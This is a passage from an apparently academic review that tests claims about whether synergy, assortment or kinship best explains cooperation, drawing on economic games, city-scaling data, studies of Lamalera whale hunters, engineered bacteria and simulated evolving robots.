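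Information is not the same as assortment, but Kamei and Putterman also measured how closely partners resembled each other. With full information, a person whose partner had given one point more in the past had typically given about half a point more too, which is much like an r of 0.5. At the higher b/c, the figure without information was only about a quarter as large. Roughly, then, quadrupling the assortment raised contributions by 2.8 points, and tripling b/c raised them by about 3. This is perhaps the closest any of these experiments comes to a common scale for comparing the two drivers, and it gives the driver Jaffe ranks first a narrow lead at most. The comparison is loose, though, because the resemblance between partners is partly a result of the contributions it is supposed to explain.

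A higher b/c also made a reputation worth protecting for longer. A player who contributes one more point recovers the loss in the next round if the next partner gives at least c/b more points in return, which is 0.54 at the lower ratio and 0.18 at the higher one. Kamei and Putterman estimated that, with full information, a point given in round one brought in about 1.5 points from later partners at the lower ratio and 1.9 at the higher, over the remaining rounds they considered. By round four, the return at the lower ratio had dropped to 0.52, just under the threshold. At the higher ratio it was still 0.24 in round seven, above the threshold. A higher b/c therefore worked partly by strengthening the incentive that partner choice created.

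Each group played four ten-round games, and reputations started afresh each time. With full information, people contributed more in the early rounds of later games, apparently because they had learned that a good reputation is profitable. They also learned to expect defection at the end. In the most favourable condition, 58 per cent gave something in the last round of the first game. In the last round of the fourth game, the share was 10 to 20 per cent across the conditions. Kamei and Putterman think that most of these people had become pessimistic about others, rather than simply learning that defecting earns more.

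### Networks with links that people can cut

David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis ran the best-known experiment on changing networks, *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011). They recruited 785 people online. In each round, a player either paid 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100 units, or paid nothing. The ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was therefore always 2, and players could not help one neighbour and refuse another.

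The four versions differed only in what happened to the links. In one, the links never changed. In another, the computer redrew the whole network at random after every round. In the other two, the computer picked 10 per cent of pairs (the slow version) or 30 per cent (the fast version) after each round, and let one member of each pair make or break the link, knowing what the other had just done.

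Cooperation declined over time in every version except the fast one. Players tended to keep links with cooperators and drop defectors, so cooperators came to have more and better connections. The slow version did no better than the fixed network, which suggests that a limited choice of partners may not be enough to sustain cooperation. But in *Cooperation and Assortativity with Dynamic Partner Updating* (2012), Jing Wang, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts found large effects even at fairly low rates of partner change.

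Wang and her coauthors also changed the payoffs. With standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided forming links with defectors but did not cut the links they already had. With modified payoffs, they cut those links, and cooperation approached 100 per cent. Because the payoffs influenced the amount of assortment, it would be hard to say how much of the increase in cooperation came from the payoffs and how much from assortment.

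As with open sorting, players in these networks have a selfish reason to cooperate, because they may lose neighbours if they defect. The randomly redrawn network controls well for change in the network itself, but not for this incentive.

### Fixed networks

A fixed network removes the competition for partners, and in several large experiments it did not increase cooperation. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma on either a square grid or a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others (*Heterogeneous Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation When Humans Play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). Cooperation reached the same level on both, similar to that in unstructured populations. Suri and Watts had found in 2011 that the network's shape did not significantly affect average contributions in an online public goods game.

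Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this to how people make decisions. Their players were more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had just cooperated and if they themselves had just cooperated, but they ignored how much their neighbours earned. If people don't copy their most successful neighbours, clusters of cooperators cannot grow as they do in Montoreano and Jaffe's simulation, whatever the structure of the network.

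Another possible explanation is that the gains were too small. Rand, Nowak and colleagues tested this in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014), using the rule that cooperation requires b/c to exceed the number of neighbours, k. They placed players on rings, linked each to the nearest players on either side, and varied b/c and k. In the control condition, they shuffled everybody's position after each round. Cooperation remained stable on fixed rings when b/c exceeded k, but declined when it did not or when players were shuffled.

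This experiment varied both b/c and a source of assortment. The result favours neither, because keeping the same neighbours did not increase cooperation when the gains were small, and large gains were not enough when the computer shuffled the players.

However, fixed neighbours are also repeated partners. A player who always meets the same two people can reward and punish them, and the reward is greater when b/c is high and less diluted when there are few neighbours. Rand and colleagues' result is therefore to be expected from reciprocity as well as from the clustering of cooperators. Reciprocity is arguably the more likely cause when people respond to what their neighbours do, as they did in Gracia-Lázaro's experiment.

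### Helping relatives

Experimenters cannot assign people to be sisters or cousins, so they vary which relative benefits. For *Kinship and Altruism* (2007), Elainie Madsen and colleagues asked British students and Zulu men in South Africa to sit against a wall without a chair, thighs parallel to the floor, for as long as they could. The position soon becomes painful. Holding it longer earned a larger reward, which went to the participant on some occasions and to a named relative on others.

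People generally held the position longer for closer relatives, though not in exact proportion to relatedness (r). Hamilton's rule does not predict exact proportionality. With a constant reward per second, a person following the rule would stop when the pain of one more second outweighed r times that second's benefit to the relative. Halving r halves the pain worth bearing for an extra second, but if pain rises steeply, this may shorten the time by only a few seconds.

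Madsen and colleagues ruled out differences in generation, sexual attraction and expected repayment as explanations. Closer relatives also tend to grow up together and feel closer to each other, and the experiment does not separate these feelings from genetic kinship. The feelings may be how kin selection works in humans, since people can't perceive genes directly.

Daniel Krupp, Lisa DeBruine and Pat Barclay varied a cue of kinship instead of kinship itself. In *A Cue of Kinship Promotes Cooperation for the Public Good* (2008), they showed players photographs of their supposed group members, some of them altered to look like the player. People contributed more when more of the faces resembled their own. A shared upbringing cannot explain this, because the faces did not belong to relatives. But the experiment tested only how people respond to a cue, since group members were no more related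 than chance would predict.

Public goods games with actual families are harder to interpret. Elizabeth Peters and colleagues (2004) had parents and children play both with their own family and with strangers. Both generations contributed more with family, though still less than the full amount. Families usually share some of their money, so part of a contribution that benefits a relative may come back to the giver. Relatives can also reward or punish one another at home. The extra contributions could therefore come from kinship, repeated interaction or a shared household budget.

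Fewer experiments cross kinship with b/c than cross sorting with b/c. The nearest equivalent is probably Steve Stewart-Williams's *Altruism Among Kin vs. Nonkin* (2007), which used people's reports of the help they gave. They reported giving more low-cost help to friends than to siblings. As the cost rose, the share going to relatives increased, and siblings received more of the highest-cost help than friends did. This is roughly what Hamilton's rule predicts, because a high cost leaves only close relatives above the threshold. It also suggests that kinship's place in Jaffe's ranking may depend on how costly the help is. However, reports of past help are much weaker evidence than the number of seconds people spent against a wall, and friends and siblings may have needed different things.

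### Friends, strangers and expected repayment

Stephen Leider, Markus Möbius, Tanya Rosenblat and Quoc-Anh Do separated several motives for generosity in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks* (2009). They mapped friendships among Harvard students, then asked students to divide money with particular people, from direct friends to strangers. Giving always cost the donor money, and the recipient made no decisions, so could not return the favor within the game.

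The experimenters also varied whether the recipient would later learn who had given the money, and whether the recipient gained more or less than the donor gave up. A gift to a stranger who would never know its source measures general generosity. Any extra amount given to a friend under the same secrecy measures favour towards friends. If the donor gives still more when the friend will find out, that increase measures expected repayment, including gratitude and the avoidance of blame.

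When giving was anonymous, students gave friends 52 per cent more than strangers. The prospect of future dealings increased giving by a further 24 per cent, but only when giving raised the total payoff. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which trading favours benefits both people only if each favour is worth more to the recipient than what the donor gives up.

This experiment varied both personal ties and b/c, and the effect of each depended partly on the other. Expected repayment increased giving only when the recipient was a friend and the gift was profitable, so the increase can't be attributed to either factor alone. Favouritism towards friends had a larger effect and didn't depend on repayment. Similarly, people in the Papua New Guinea experiment gave more to members of their own group in a single anonymous exchange. If the gain from giving had been larger, expected repayment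 might have had the larger effect. The 52 per cent doesn't measure the effect of assortment, because friendship is not the same as meeting fellow cooperators.

Leider and his coauthors did find assortment among friends. Students who were more generous to strangers tended to have friends who were too. The experimenters had not sorted them, but we cannot tell from the data whether generous people seek each other out or friends gradually become alike.

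## Economic data from cities, firms and communities

Laboratory games involve small sums and last an hour or two, so data on whole societies could be a valuable check on their results. Jaffe relies on such data when he claims that economic studies show synergy to be the main driver of cooperation, but he cites only Corning's theoretical paper for this conclusion. Elsewhere he mentions the evidence he presumably has in mind, mostly in a line or less: his own measurements of energy use, research on city size, studies linking national wealth to specialisation, and studies of company mergers.

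### Energy use in insect colonies and cities

In *Quantifying social synergy in insect and human societies* (2010), Jaffe compared societies by how much energy each member uses. He calculated this in watts from the carbon dioxide that ant and termite colonies give off, and from annual electricity use per head in cities in Denmark, the United States and Brazil. Energy use per individual fell as societies grew, and Jaffe treated the steepness of the fall as a measure of social synergy. By this measure, Brazil's cities had more synergy than those in Denmark or the United States.

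The insect results probably reflect a real effect of group size. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* reports experiments in which changing a colony's size affected how much energy it used. A finer division of labour could be the reason, but insects in larger colonies are also less active, which accounts for part of the difference. An insect that sits idle while others work uses little energy, so some of the synergy Jaffe measured could be shirking.

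The human results may not hold in other countries. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) found in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* that household electricity use per head was the same in large and small German cities. Total electricity use per head was about 5 per cent higher in a city twice the size. Where use per head falls with size, as in Jaffe's data, smaller homes or lower incomes could be the cause.

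It is also doubtful whether insects and people belong on the same scale. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* points out that energy use rises more slowly than colony size in insects, whereas models of cities predict that the energy spent on moving people, goods and information rises faster than population.

Jaffe has kept to physical measures since then. In *A Law for Irreversible Thermodynamics?*, Jaffe (2025) reports that in all the cases of synergy he studied, entropy fell and free energy, the energy available for work, rose. These quantities don't depend on who does the work or who benefits, so measuring them can't show whether an individual would do better by defecting.

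### Output and city size

Research on cities provides much more data. It usually fits the formula

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is some total such as wages, and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, the amount per head is the same in cities of every size. If β is above 1, the amount per head rises with population. Here are some of the exponents that Bettencourt and colleagues reported, with the difference per head that each implies between one city and another twice its size.

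| Quantity | Where | β | Difference per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New patents** | United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| **Economic output** | European Union | 1.26 | +20% |
| **Serious crimes** | United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| **Economic output** | China | 1.15 | +11% |
| **Total wages** | United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| **Household electricity use** | Germany | 1.00 | 0% |
| **Road surface** | Germany | 0.83 | −11% |

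Jaffe cites a later paper, *The Origins of Scaling in Cities* (2013), in which the physicist Luís Bettencourt tried to explain these numbers. Bettencourt assumes that a city's output is proportional to the number of interactions between its residents. The number of people each resident meets is proportional to population density, N/A, where N is the city's population and A is its area, so total output is proportional to N²/A.

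Residents must also earn enough to travel across the city, a distance proportional to √A. Output per head, which is proportional to N/A, must therefore grow in proportion to √A. Area then grows as N^(2/3) and total output as N^(4/3), which is too fast to fit the data. In Bettencourt's fuller model, people meet along roads and other networks. If each new resident adds a stretch of network as long as the average distance between residents, the area of the network grows as N^(5/6). Dividing N² by this area instead of A gives total output an exponent of 7/6, or 12 per cent more output per head in a city with twice the population.

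The measured exponent for 363 American metropolitan areas in 2006 was 1.126, or about 9 per cent more per person when population doubles. This is close to the prediction, but the difference exceeds the margin of error. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* reports similar exponents for Sweden, with 1.13 for property tax and 1.20 for company turnover.

These regularities fit Jaffe's view that people produce more together than apart. But the model assumes a value for the average interaction and doesn't explain why people cooperate. Some of its interactions are harmful, such as crimes, and a city can exist as long as the benefits of interaction outweigh the harms. In the American data, serious crime rose with city size slightly faster than wages did. Larger cities therefore seem to offer more opportunities both to people who cooperate and to people who exploit cooperators.

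### How much of the extra output comes from interaction

Part of the extra output of large cities probably comes from who lives there. In Bettencourt and colleagues' data, the exponent was 1.25 for the number of inventors and 1.27 for patents. A city twice as large therefore had about 19 per cent more inventors per head, but each inventor produced only about 1 per cent more patents. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) also attributes the surplus of patents to a higher share of inventors. If inventors moved to large cities to be near other inventors, this looks more like assortment than synergy, although it groups people by skill rather than by willingness to cooperate.

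The averages also hide large differences within cities. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* used data on individuals' productivity, inventions and connections in Sweden, Russia and the United States. Between 36 and 80 per cent of the faster-than-population growth came from the extreme top of each city's distribution. The average therefore overstates what a typical resident gains from living in a larger city, and that typical gain is what would matter for most people's willingness to cooperate.

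Some of the wage advantage of larger cities could be a statistical accident. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) describes a simulation that gave everybody a random wage from the same skewed distribution, regardless of city size. Average wages still tended to be higher in larger cities. A city of a million people will probably include several of the rare, enormous wages that raise the average, while a town of a thousand will usually have none.

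Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, questioned whether the exponents are as general as Bettencourt proposed. They drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways by varying the thresholds for population density and commuting to the centre. Total income rose only in proportion to population wherever they drew the boundaries.

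The result for patents depended on which places counted as cities. Patents rose faster than population among places with over 10,000 people, but not clearly among those with over 50,000. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had a great many. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may distort the pattern for the whole country. Their results make it hard to treat a high exponent as a law of social life, though they don't refute the American results.

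Comparing many cities in one year may also reveal little about how a single city changes as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, show this most clearly with land area. In the 19 cities they studied, each city's area grew roughly in proportion to its own population. But when they compared the cities in a single year, the exponent relating area to population was only 0.5 to 0.7, because density varied for reasons specific to each city.

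For American wages, Marquis and Barthelemy found an exponent of 1.13 across cities, but an average of 4 to 5 within cities over time. Inflation and new technology also raise wages over time, so the larger figure is not evidence of enormous synergy. If a city's population grows by 10 per cent while its total wages rise by 50 per cent, partly because of inflation and new technology, the exponent over time is about 4.3, even if the population growth produced no synergy.

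Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, followed wages in 73 Swedish labour markets from 1990 to 2012. Wages per head were higher in larger places, but they reliably rose with population growth in the predicted way only in the dominant cities. Large cities in many countries produce more per head, but it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from people working together.

### Specialised nations and merged firms

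At the national level, Jaffe cites *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (2014), in which Ricardo Hausmann, César Hidalgo and colleagues used countries' exports to estimate how much specialised knowledge each country can combine. A country scores highly if it exports many different products that few other countries export. Among 75 countries that depended little on natural resources, the score accounted for about three quarters of the differences in income per head. Countries whose scores were high for their income also tended to grow faster afterwards.

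Jaffe and his coauthors found in 2013 that, among middle-income countries, those publishing relatively more physics and chemistry grew faster over the next five years than those publishing relatively more medicine and pharmacy. Jaffe later described the division of labour in academic research as the best explanation of nations' relative economic success. But the study didn't measure division of labour. It compared which subjects researchers worked on, and a country could publish a lot of physics with little division of labour.

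Both studies are more informative than a comparison of rich and poor countries because they also include later growth. It is still unclear what causes what. A government may invest in physics because it expects its industries to expand. Trust may also come before specialisation, since a business that depends on dozens of specialised suppliers is risky where suppliers often break their promises. In that case, cooperation would help to explain specialisation, as well as the reverse.

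Studies of mergers get closer to measuring synergy, because they can compare two firms before and after they combine. Michael Bradley, Anand Desai and E. Han Kim (1983) found that an offer to buy a company usually raised its share price, even if the offer failed. The price stayed high if another buyer later took over the company, but fell back to about its old level if nobody did. This suggests that the price rose because investors expected gains from combining two firms, and not simply because they had learned that the company was undervalued.

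Investors' expectations can be wrong, however. In *The Profitability of Mergers* (1989), David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer found that acquired American manufacturing businesses were unusually profitable before the merger and less so afterwards. The main exception was mergers between companies of similar size. Jaffe, who is well aware that combining people or firms can also waste effort, lists this study in his references, along with a Finnish one in which small and medium-sized firms with larger boards were less profitable.

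A merger is also an odd example of cooperation because it removes the conflict of interest. Suppose one firm could spend 4 units to save another firm 10. If the firms have separate owners, the first firm loses 4 by helping, but an owner of both firms gains 6. This is much like raising relatedness (r) to 1 in Hamilton's rule, since the owner values the second firm's benefit as much as the first firm's cost. The same saving was possible before the merger, so the gain does not show that synergy alone made the firms cooperate.

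### From large gains to lasting cooperation

The studies of cities and mergers estimate how much people gain by combining their efforts, and the national studies correlate specialisation with wealth. None of these studies compares synergy with assortment or kinship as a cause of cooperation.

Even a large gain may leave the temptation to cheat unchanged. If moving to a larger city raises every payoff in the donation game by 9 per cent, the benefit b rises from 10 to 10.9 and the cost c from 4 to 4.36. The ratio b/c is still 2.5, so cooperation in a single meeting still requires a relatedness above 0.4, and cooperation in a repeated game requires the same chance of another round as before. A richer society makes cooperation easier only if b rises faster than c, if joint work brings an extra benefit, or if cheaters have more to lose from being excluded.

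Jaffe's supporters could reasonably reply that most residents of a large city are unrelated, so kinship can hardly explain their cooperation, and that strangers keep cooperating because the gains from trade are large. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's laboratory games, a large enough interaction benefit eliminated constant defection among strangers who expected about four rounds together. Traders who would lose a profitable market by cheating have a similar reason to be honest.

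But traders can also go to court, and they choose whom to deal with. A wholesaler who sells on credit only to shops with good references is practising assortment among strangers. If those shops nearly always pay, the reason could be the value of future orders, the threat of a lawsuit or the wholesaler's careful choice of customers, and the trade's profitability does not show which.

A real test would need a change in the gains from cooperation that did not also change the courts or how people choose partners. A new railway that made trade between two towns more profitable might come close. Researchers would have to count broken agreements before and after it opened, rather than measure the volume of trade, which would rise even if nobody became more honest. They would also need separate counts for trade with relatives, with partners people had chosen, and with partners they had not chosen.

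To rank synergy above assortment, the researchers would then have to compare the railway with a change in assortment, such as a new credit register that helped traders avoid cheats. They could, for example, compare doubling the profit per sale with doubling the gap between honest and dishonest traders' chances of meeting an honest partner.

### Kinship and trust in strangers

Economists have studied kinship more directly, by comparing how societies organise families. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Benjamin Enke (2019) built an index of kinship tightness from anthropologists' records of traditional societies. A society scored highly if its people lived in extended families, moved in with relatives after marrying, traced descent through only one parent's line and formed local clans. Enke then matched these records to surveys of people living today.

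People from societies with tight kinship trusted strangers less relative to people they knew, and valued loyalty to their community more. People from societies with looser kinship were more likely to believe that the same moral rules apply to everyone. Enke interprets these patterns as two ways of enforcing cooperation, one suited to small groups of relatives and the other to dealings with outsiders.

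Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation*, and proposed a historical cause. The medieval Western Church banned cousin marriage and weakened extended families in other ways. Populations that had lived under the Church for longer had looser kinship, and their descendants tended to be more individualistic and to trust strangers more.

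Schulz and his coauthors also found that voluntary blood donation was less common in countries with stronger kinship ties, and that diplomats from those countries left more parking tickets unpaid in New York. Both behaviours are fair measures of cooperation with strangers, because blood donors do not know the recipients and immunity protected the diplomats from having to pay.

The Church's marriage rules are useful evidence because present-day trust cannot have caused them. But the Church also brought schools, monasteries and new forms of law, which may have affected trust independently of families. Schulz and his coauthors also compared immigrants' children who grew up in the same country. This removes many differences in present-day institutions, but not everything that parents pass on.

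Both studies suggest that kinship affects whom people cooperate with, but neither shows that it is a weak cause of cooperation. Family members may work together, lend to each other and defend each other while still mistrusting outsiders, and a survey about strangers would miss most of that cooperation. The indices also describe customs rather than relatedness (r). Two brothers have an r of 1/2 both in a society of clans and in one where they live a thousand kilometres apart.

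Enke also found that the link between loose kinship and economic development grew stronger over time. We would expect this if trusting strangers brought little advantage when most trade was local, and a larger one once factories and long-distance markets let people gain more from working with outsiders. If so, the benefit of cooperating with strangers and the habit of doing so reinforced each other.

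### Sharing food

Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven (2013) come closest to using field data to compare several causes of cooperation on a common scale. In *Reciprocity explains food sharing in humans and other primates independent of kin selection and tolerated scrounging*, they combined results from 32 populations of human foragers and other primates to test whether individuals gave more food to those who gave more to them, after controlling for kinship and tolerated scrounging (giving up food that isn't worth defending).

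Jaeggi and Gurven found a correlation between giving and receiving of 0.20 to 0.48, depending on how strictly they controlled for other explanations. The correlation was similar in humans and other primates. Kinship and tolerated scrounging had effects of about the same size as reciprocity.

Synergy is not among the causes they compared, although it was probably present throughout. A hunter with 50 kilos of meat gains little from the last kilo, while a hungry neighbour would gain a lot from it, so sharing has a high benefit-to-cost ratio when one family has plenty and another has none. This high ratio may well be why food sharing is so common. But studies of food sharing mostly record who gave to whom, so it is much easier to compare relatives with non-relatives than valuable gifts with less valuable ones.

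Some of the apparent reciprocity in these data could also be assortment. If two generous families choose each other as neighbours, each will give and receive a lot even if neither responds to what the other does. Repeated observations of the same families could help distinguish reciprocity from assortment by showing whether a family gives less after its neighbour stops giving.

### The whale hunters of Lamalera

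In Lamalera, a village on the Indonesian island of Lembata, men hunt sperm whales with harpoons from open wooden boats. Each boat needs a crew of at least eight and may carry up to fourteen. In *Rousseau's Whale Hunt?* (2002), Michael Alvard and David Nolin compared whaling with fishing and found that men did better on average by joining a whaling crew, but only if enough others also joined. They therefore described the hunt as a coordination problem, like the stag hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

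An example with invented numbers shows how the gains from whaling, the lineages that supply the crews, and kinship could each help to launch a boat. Suppose a man brings home 3 kilos of food from a day of fishing alone, and 5 kilos on average from a day of hunting whales. If fewer than eight men come to the beach, the boat stays ashore and those who came bring home nothing. Going to the beach is therefore worthwhile only if the boat has more than a 60 per cent chance (3/5) of sailing.

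If exactly eight men are available, all the other seven have to come. Each must be about 93 per cent likely to turn up for the chance of all seven coming to be roughly 60 per cent (0.93⁷ ≈ 0.6). The table shows how this requirement changes when one of the men's circumstances changes and the others stay the same.

| Circumstances | How likely each of the others must be to come |
|---|---|
| **Eight men available, 5 kilos each** | 93% |
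| **Eight men, 10 kilos each** | 84% |
| **Eight men, all cousins of one another** | 85% |
| **Nine men available instead of eight** | 83% |
| **Twelve men available instead of eight** | 62% |

In the second row, the catch is larger, so a wasted day is a smaller risk relative to a successful hunt. In the third, a man who stays away also deprives his seven cousins of their catch. Under Hamilton's rule, one eighth of their 35 kilos counts as a benefit to him, which adds about 4.4 kilos to his own 5. In the last two rows, the boat can sail even if some men stay at home.

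Doubling the catch, making the crew cousins and adding one spare man all have about the same effect here. Adding four spare men has a much larger effect, but only because it is a larger change. Some conditions are necessary whatever the others are. If whaling brought in less than 3 kilos per man, unrelated men would do better to fish, however reliable the crew was. If only seven men were available, the boat could not sail, so no catch would be large enough.

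In the real village, the men expected to join a hunt mostly belong to the same lineage, a group that traces descent through fathers. Lineages are closely tied to particular boats, and customary rules divide each catch among the crew, the boat's owners and craftsmen such as the harpoon maker. A man who joins a crew therefore knows roughly who else should come and what his share will be. The rules still give owners some temptation to stay at home, since they can receive meat from hunts they did not join.

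In *Kinship, Lineage, and an Evolutionary Perspective on Cooperative Hunting Groups in Indonesia*, Alvard (2003) tested whether lineage or genetic kinship better explained who hunted together. He had crew lists for all 853 hunts between May and early August 1999, and family histories for 189 hunters. Crew members were much more closely related than expected by chance, but mainly because members of a lineage are relatives. Once he took lineage into account, genetic relatedness explained little about who sailed with whom.

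The effects of lineage and genetic relatedness can be separated because the two do not always coincide. A man is equally related to his paternal uncle's son and his maternal aunt's son, but the first belongs to the man's lineage and the second usually does not. In Lamalera, lineage was clearly the better predictor of who crewed a boat together.

Alvard's *Genetic and Cultural Kinship among the Lamaleran Whale Hunters* (2011) suggests a practical reason for this. Close relatives form groups that are tightly connected but too small. More distant relatives are numerous enough, but they form a loose network, because a man's cousins have other cousins to whom he is not related. If each man hunted with his own relatives, the men would disagree about who should crew which boat, because no two would have quite the same list of relatives. Lineages avoid this problem because all their members share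 the same list.

Sharing food within the village, by contrast, takes only two households. For *Food-Sharing Networks in Lamalera, Indonesia*, Nolin (2010) asked all 317 households in the village which others they had most often given food to and received food from. Households were much more likely to give to relatives, neighbours and households that gave to them. Kinship and distance had largely independent effects, and reciprocity was more common between households that were related or lived near each other.

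Within the same village, kinship seems to matter more for sharing food than for crewing boats. This is fairly good evidence against a fixed ranking of kinship and other kinds of assortment, because the people and culture are the same and only the task differs. It is weaker evidence about how either began. Lineage membership passes from father to son, so even boat crews rely on a form of kinship. The crew lists also record who sailed together, and a lineage might include both reliable men and men who often stay at home.

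The Lamalera studies provide the least evidence about synergy, although the boats probably exist mainly because whales are so large. Alvard and Nolin estimated the gains from whaling compared with fishing, but they did not measure how changes in those gains affected cooperation within crews. Catches vary during a season, so researchers could check whether fewer men come to the beach after several poor weeks, and whether lineages with many spare men keep sailing after others stop.

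## Experiments and comparisons in microbes, animals and robots

Experimenters can set relatedness (r), benefits (b) and costs (c) in bacteria and simulated robots, whereas researchers in Lamalera could not change how closely the hunters were related or how large the whales were. Jaffe writes that such experiments validated his simulations, in which cooperation could not sustain itself without social synergy. He cites a review by Bernard Crespi and two experiments on bacteria. In both experiments, cooperation had to be productive, but it also needed assortment.

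### Bacteria that share a resistance signal

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009), John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers make a signalling molecule that seeps into neighbouring cells and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. Nonproducers carry the same resistance gene but don't use resources to make the molecule. When the researchers grew the two strains together in the antibiotic, nonproducers multiplied faster in every mixture.

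Producers could still become more common overall, because mixtures with more producers grew more. The paper illustrates this with three imaginary groups that start at the same size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers at the start** | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| **Growth of the group** | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| **Producers at the end** | 70% | 45% | 20% | 53% |

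The producers' share falls by five percentage points in each group, but the group with the most producers ends up three times as large as the group with the fewest. The real bacteria behaved the same way. Pooling ten mixtures, which ranged from about 10 to 95 per cent producers, raised the producers' overall share by about 10 percentage points on average.

The experimenters had prepared those mixtures by hand. To find out whether chance could create enough variation, they diluted a culture so heavily that each of 288 small wells started with very few cells, let the cells multiply, and then pooled the wells. If a well has two founders that multiply equally, half the cells in it descend from the same founder as any given cell, so r is 1/2. With ten such founders, r is 1/10. The producers' share of the population grew when the average number of founders was small enough, rising from 10 per cent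 to more than 95 per cent after several rounds.

The molecule and the burden of making it were the same whatever the number of founders, so the gain from cooperating was not enough on its own to favour producers. Assortment was not enough on its own either. If the cultures grow to their maximum size, groups with 20 and 80 per cent producers end up about equally large, and the producers' advantage disappears. As in Hamilton's rule, the gain and the assortment are multiplied together, so producers have no advantage if either is absent.

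In *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010), the sequel that Jaffe cites, Chuang and his coauthors found that the benefits did not rise linearly with the number of producers, which limited how well Hamilton's rule could predict the outcome. This supports paying attention to synergy, but it does not make assortment unnecessary.

*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* describes a later version in which cells need the shared molecule to survive a lethal antibiotic. When nonproducers take over, the population collapses. The collapse can help cooperation recover, probably because the few survivors start new groups that differ widely in their share of producers.

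### Cooperation between two species of bacteria

The experiment in William Harcombe's *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species* (2010) suits Jaffe's purposes better, since the partners cannot be kin. Harcombe grew *Salmonella* with a mutant of *E. coli* that could not make an amino acid it needed. The only sugar was lactose, and the *Salmonella* lived on the waste that *E. coli* released after digesting it. The *Salmonella* evolved to excrete the missing amino acid, at a cost to itself.

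This cooperation disappeared if Harcombe removed the spatial structure, or if *Salmonella* didn't feed on the waste and so gained nothing from helping *E. coli*. On a surface, a *Salmonella* cell that leaks the amino acid feeds the *E. coli* next to it, and their waste goes mostly to that cell and its descendants. In a stirred flask, the extra waste reaches all the *Salmonella* equally, so a cell that leaks nothing benefits just as much.

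The potential gain from trading amino acid for waste also exists in the flask, but it did not sustain cooperation because helpers and non-helpers shared it equally. The experiment therefore supports Jaffe's claim that synergy matters between species, but contradicts his claim that assortment is unnecessary. The assortment here is between a gene in one species and help from another, the kind that Fletcher and Doebeli describe.

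Even with large gains and assortment, cooperation did not evolve easily, because these conditions can favour a mutation only once it has appeared. Harcombe's *Salmonella* strain already had a mutation that made it resistant to a toxic imitation of the amino acid methionine. According to *Parallel Mutations Result in a Wide Range of Cooperation and Community Consequences*, repeated attempts to start from ordinary *Salmonella* failed. Douglas, Chubiz and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis*, report one success with an unmodified strain, but cooperation evolved slowly and the strain produced little methionine.

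Assortment can arise without an experimenter arranging it. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes populations that exchanged essential nutrients, alongside cheaters that took nutrients and gave none. The cells started in random positions, but as they grew into open space, cooperators ended up with more partners beside them than cheaters did, because a cooperator's neighbours flourish and stay next to it while a cheater's neighbours starve. The less a cheater contributed, the more the growing cells excluded it. In this case the benefit of cooperating produced the assortment, so crediting the result to only one of them would be arbitrary.

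### Robots with adjustable relatedness

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) varied both drivers in one design, which few others have done. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that searched for food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item either kept the reward, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could share a reward worth b. An artificial neural network controlled each robot's movements and this choice, and 33 genes set the strength of the network's connections.

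The experimenters set relatedness (r) by cloning. Eight copies of one robot gave an r of 1, eight robots drawn at random gave an r of 0, and mixtures of clones gave values in between. Three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third, for example, gave an r of about 0.25. Five levels of relatedness and five benefit-to-cost ratios made 25 combinations, each with 20 separate populations that evolved for 500 generations. The table shows how much the robots shared at the end.

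| Benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | Little | Much | Much | Much | Much |
| **4** | Little | Varied | Much | Much | Much |
| **2** | Little | Little | Varied | Much | Much |
| **1.33** | Little | Little | Little | Varied | Much |
| **1** | Little | Little | Little | Little | Varied |

Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In the four combinations where r equaled c/b, sharing brought no gain or loss, and populations drifted in different directions from the starting level of one half.

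Without its first row and first column, the table is symmetrical, and neither driver comes first. The first column is a problem for Jaffe, because unrelated robots could not sustain sharing even when the benefit was a hundred times the cost, which is ten times the highest ratio Montoreano and Jaffe tested. Complete relatedness, by contrast, favoured sharing at a ratio of only 1.33, but not when the benefit only equalled the cost.

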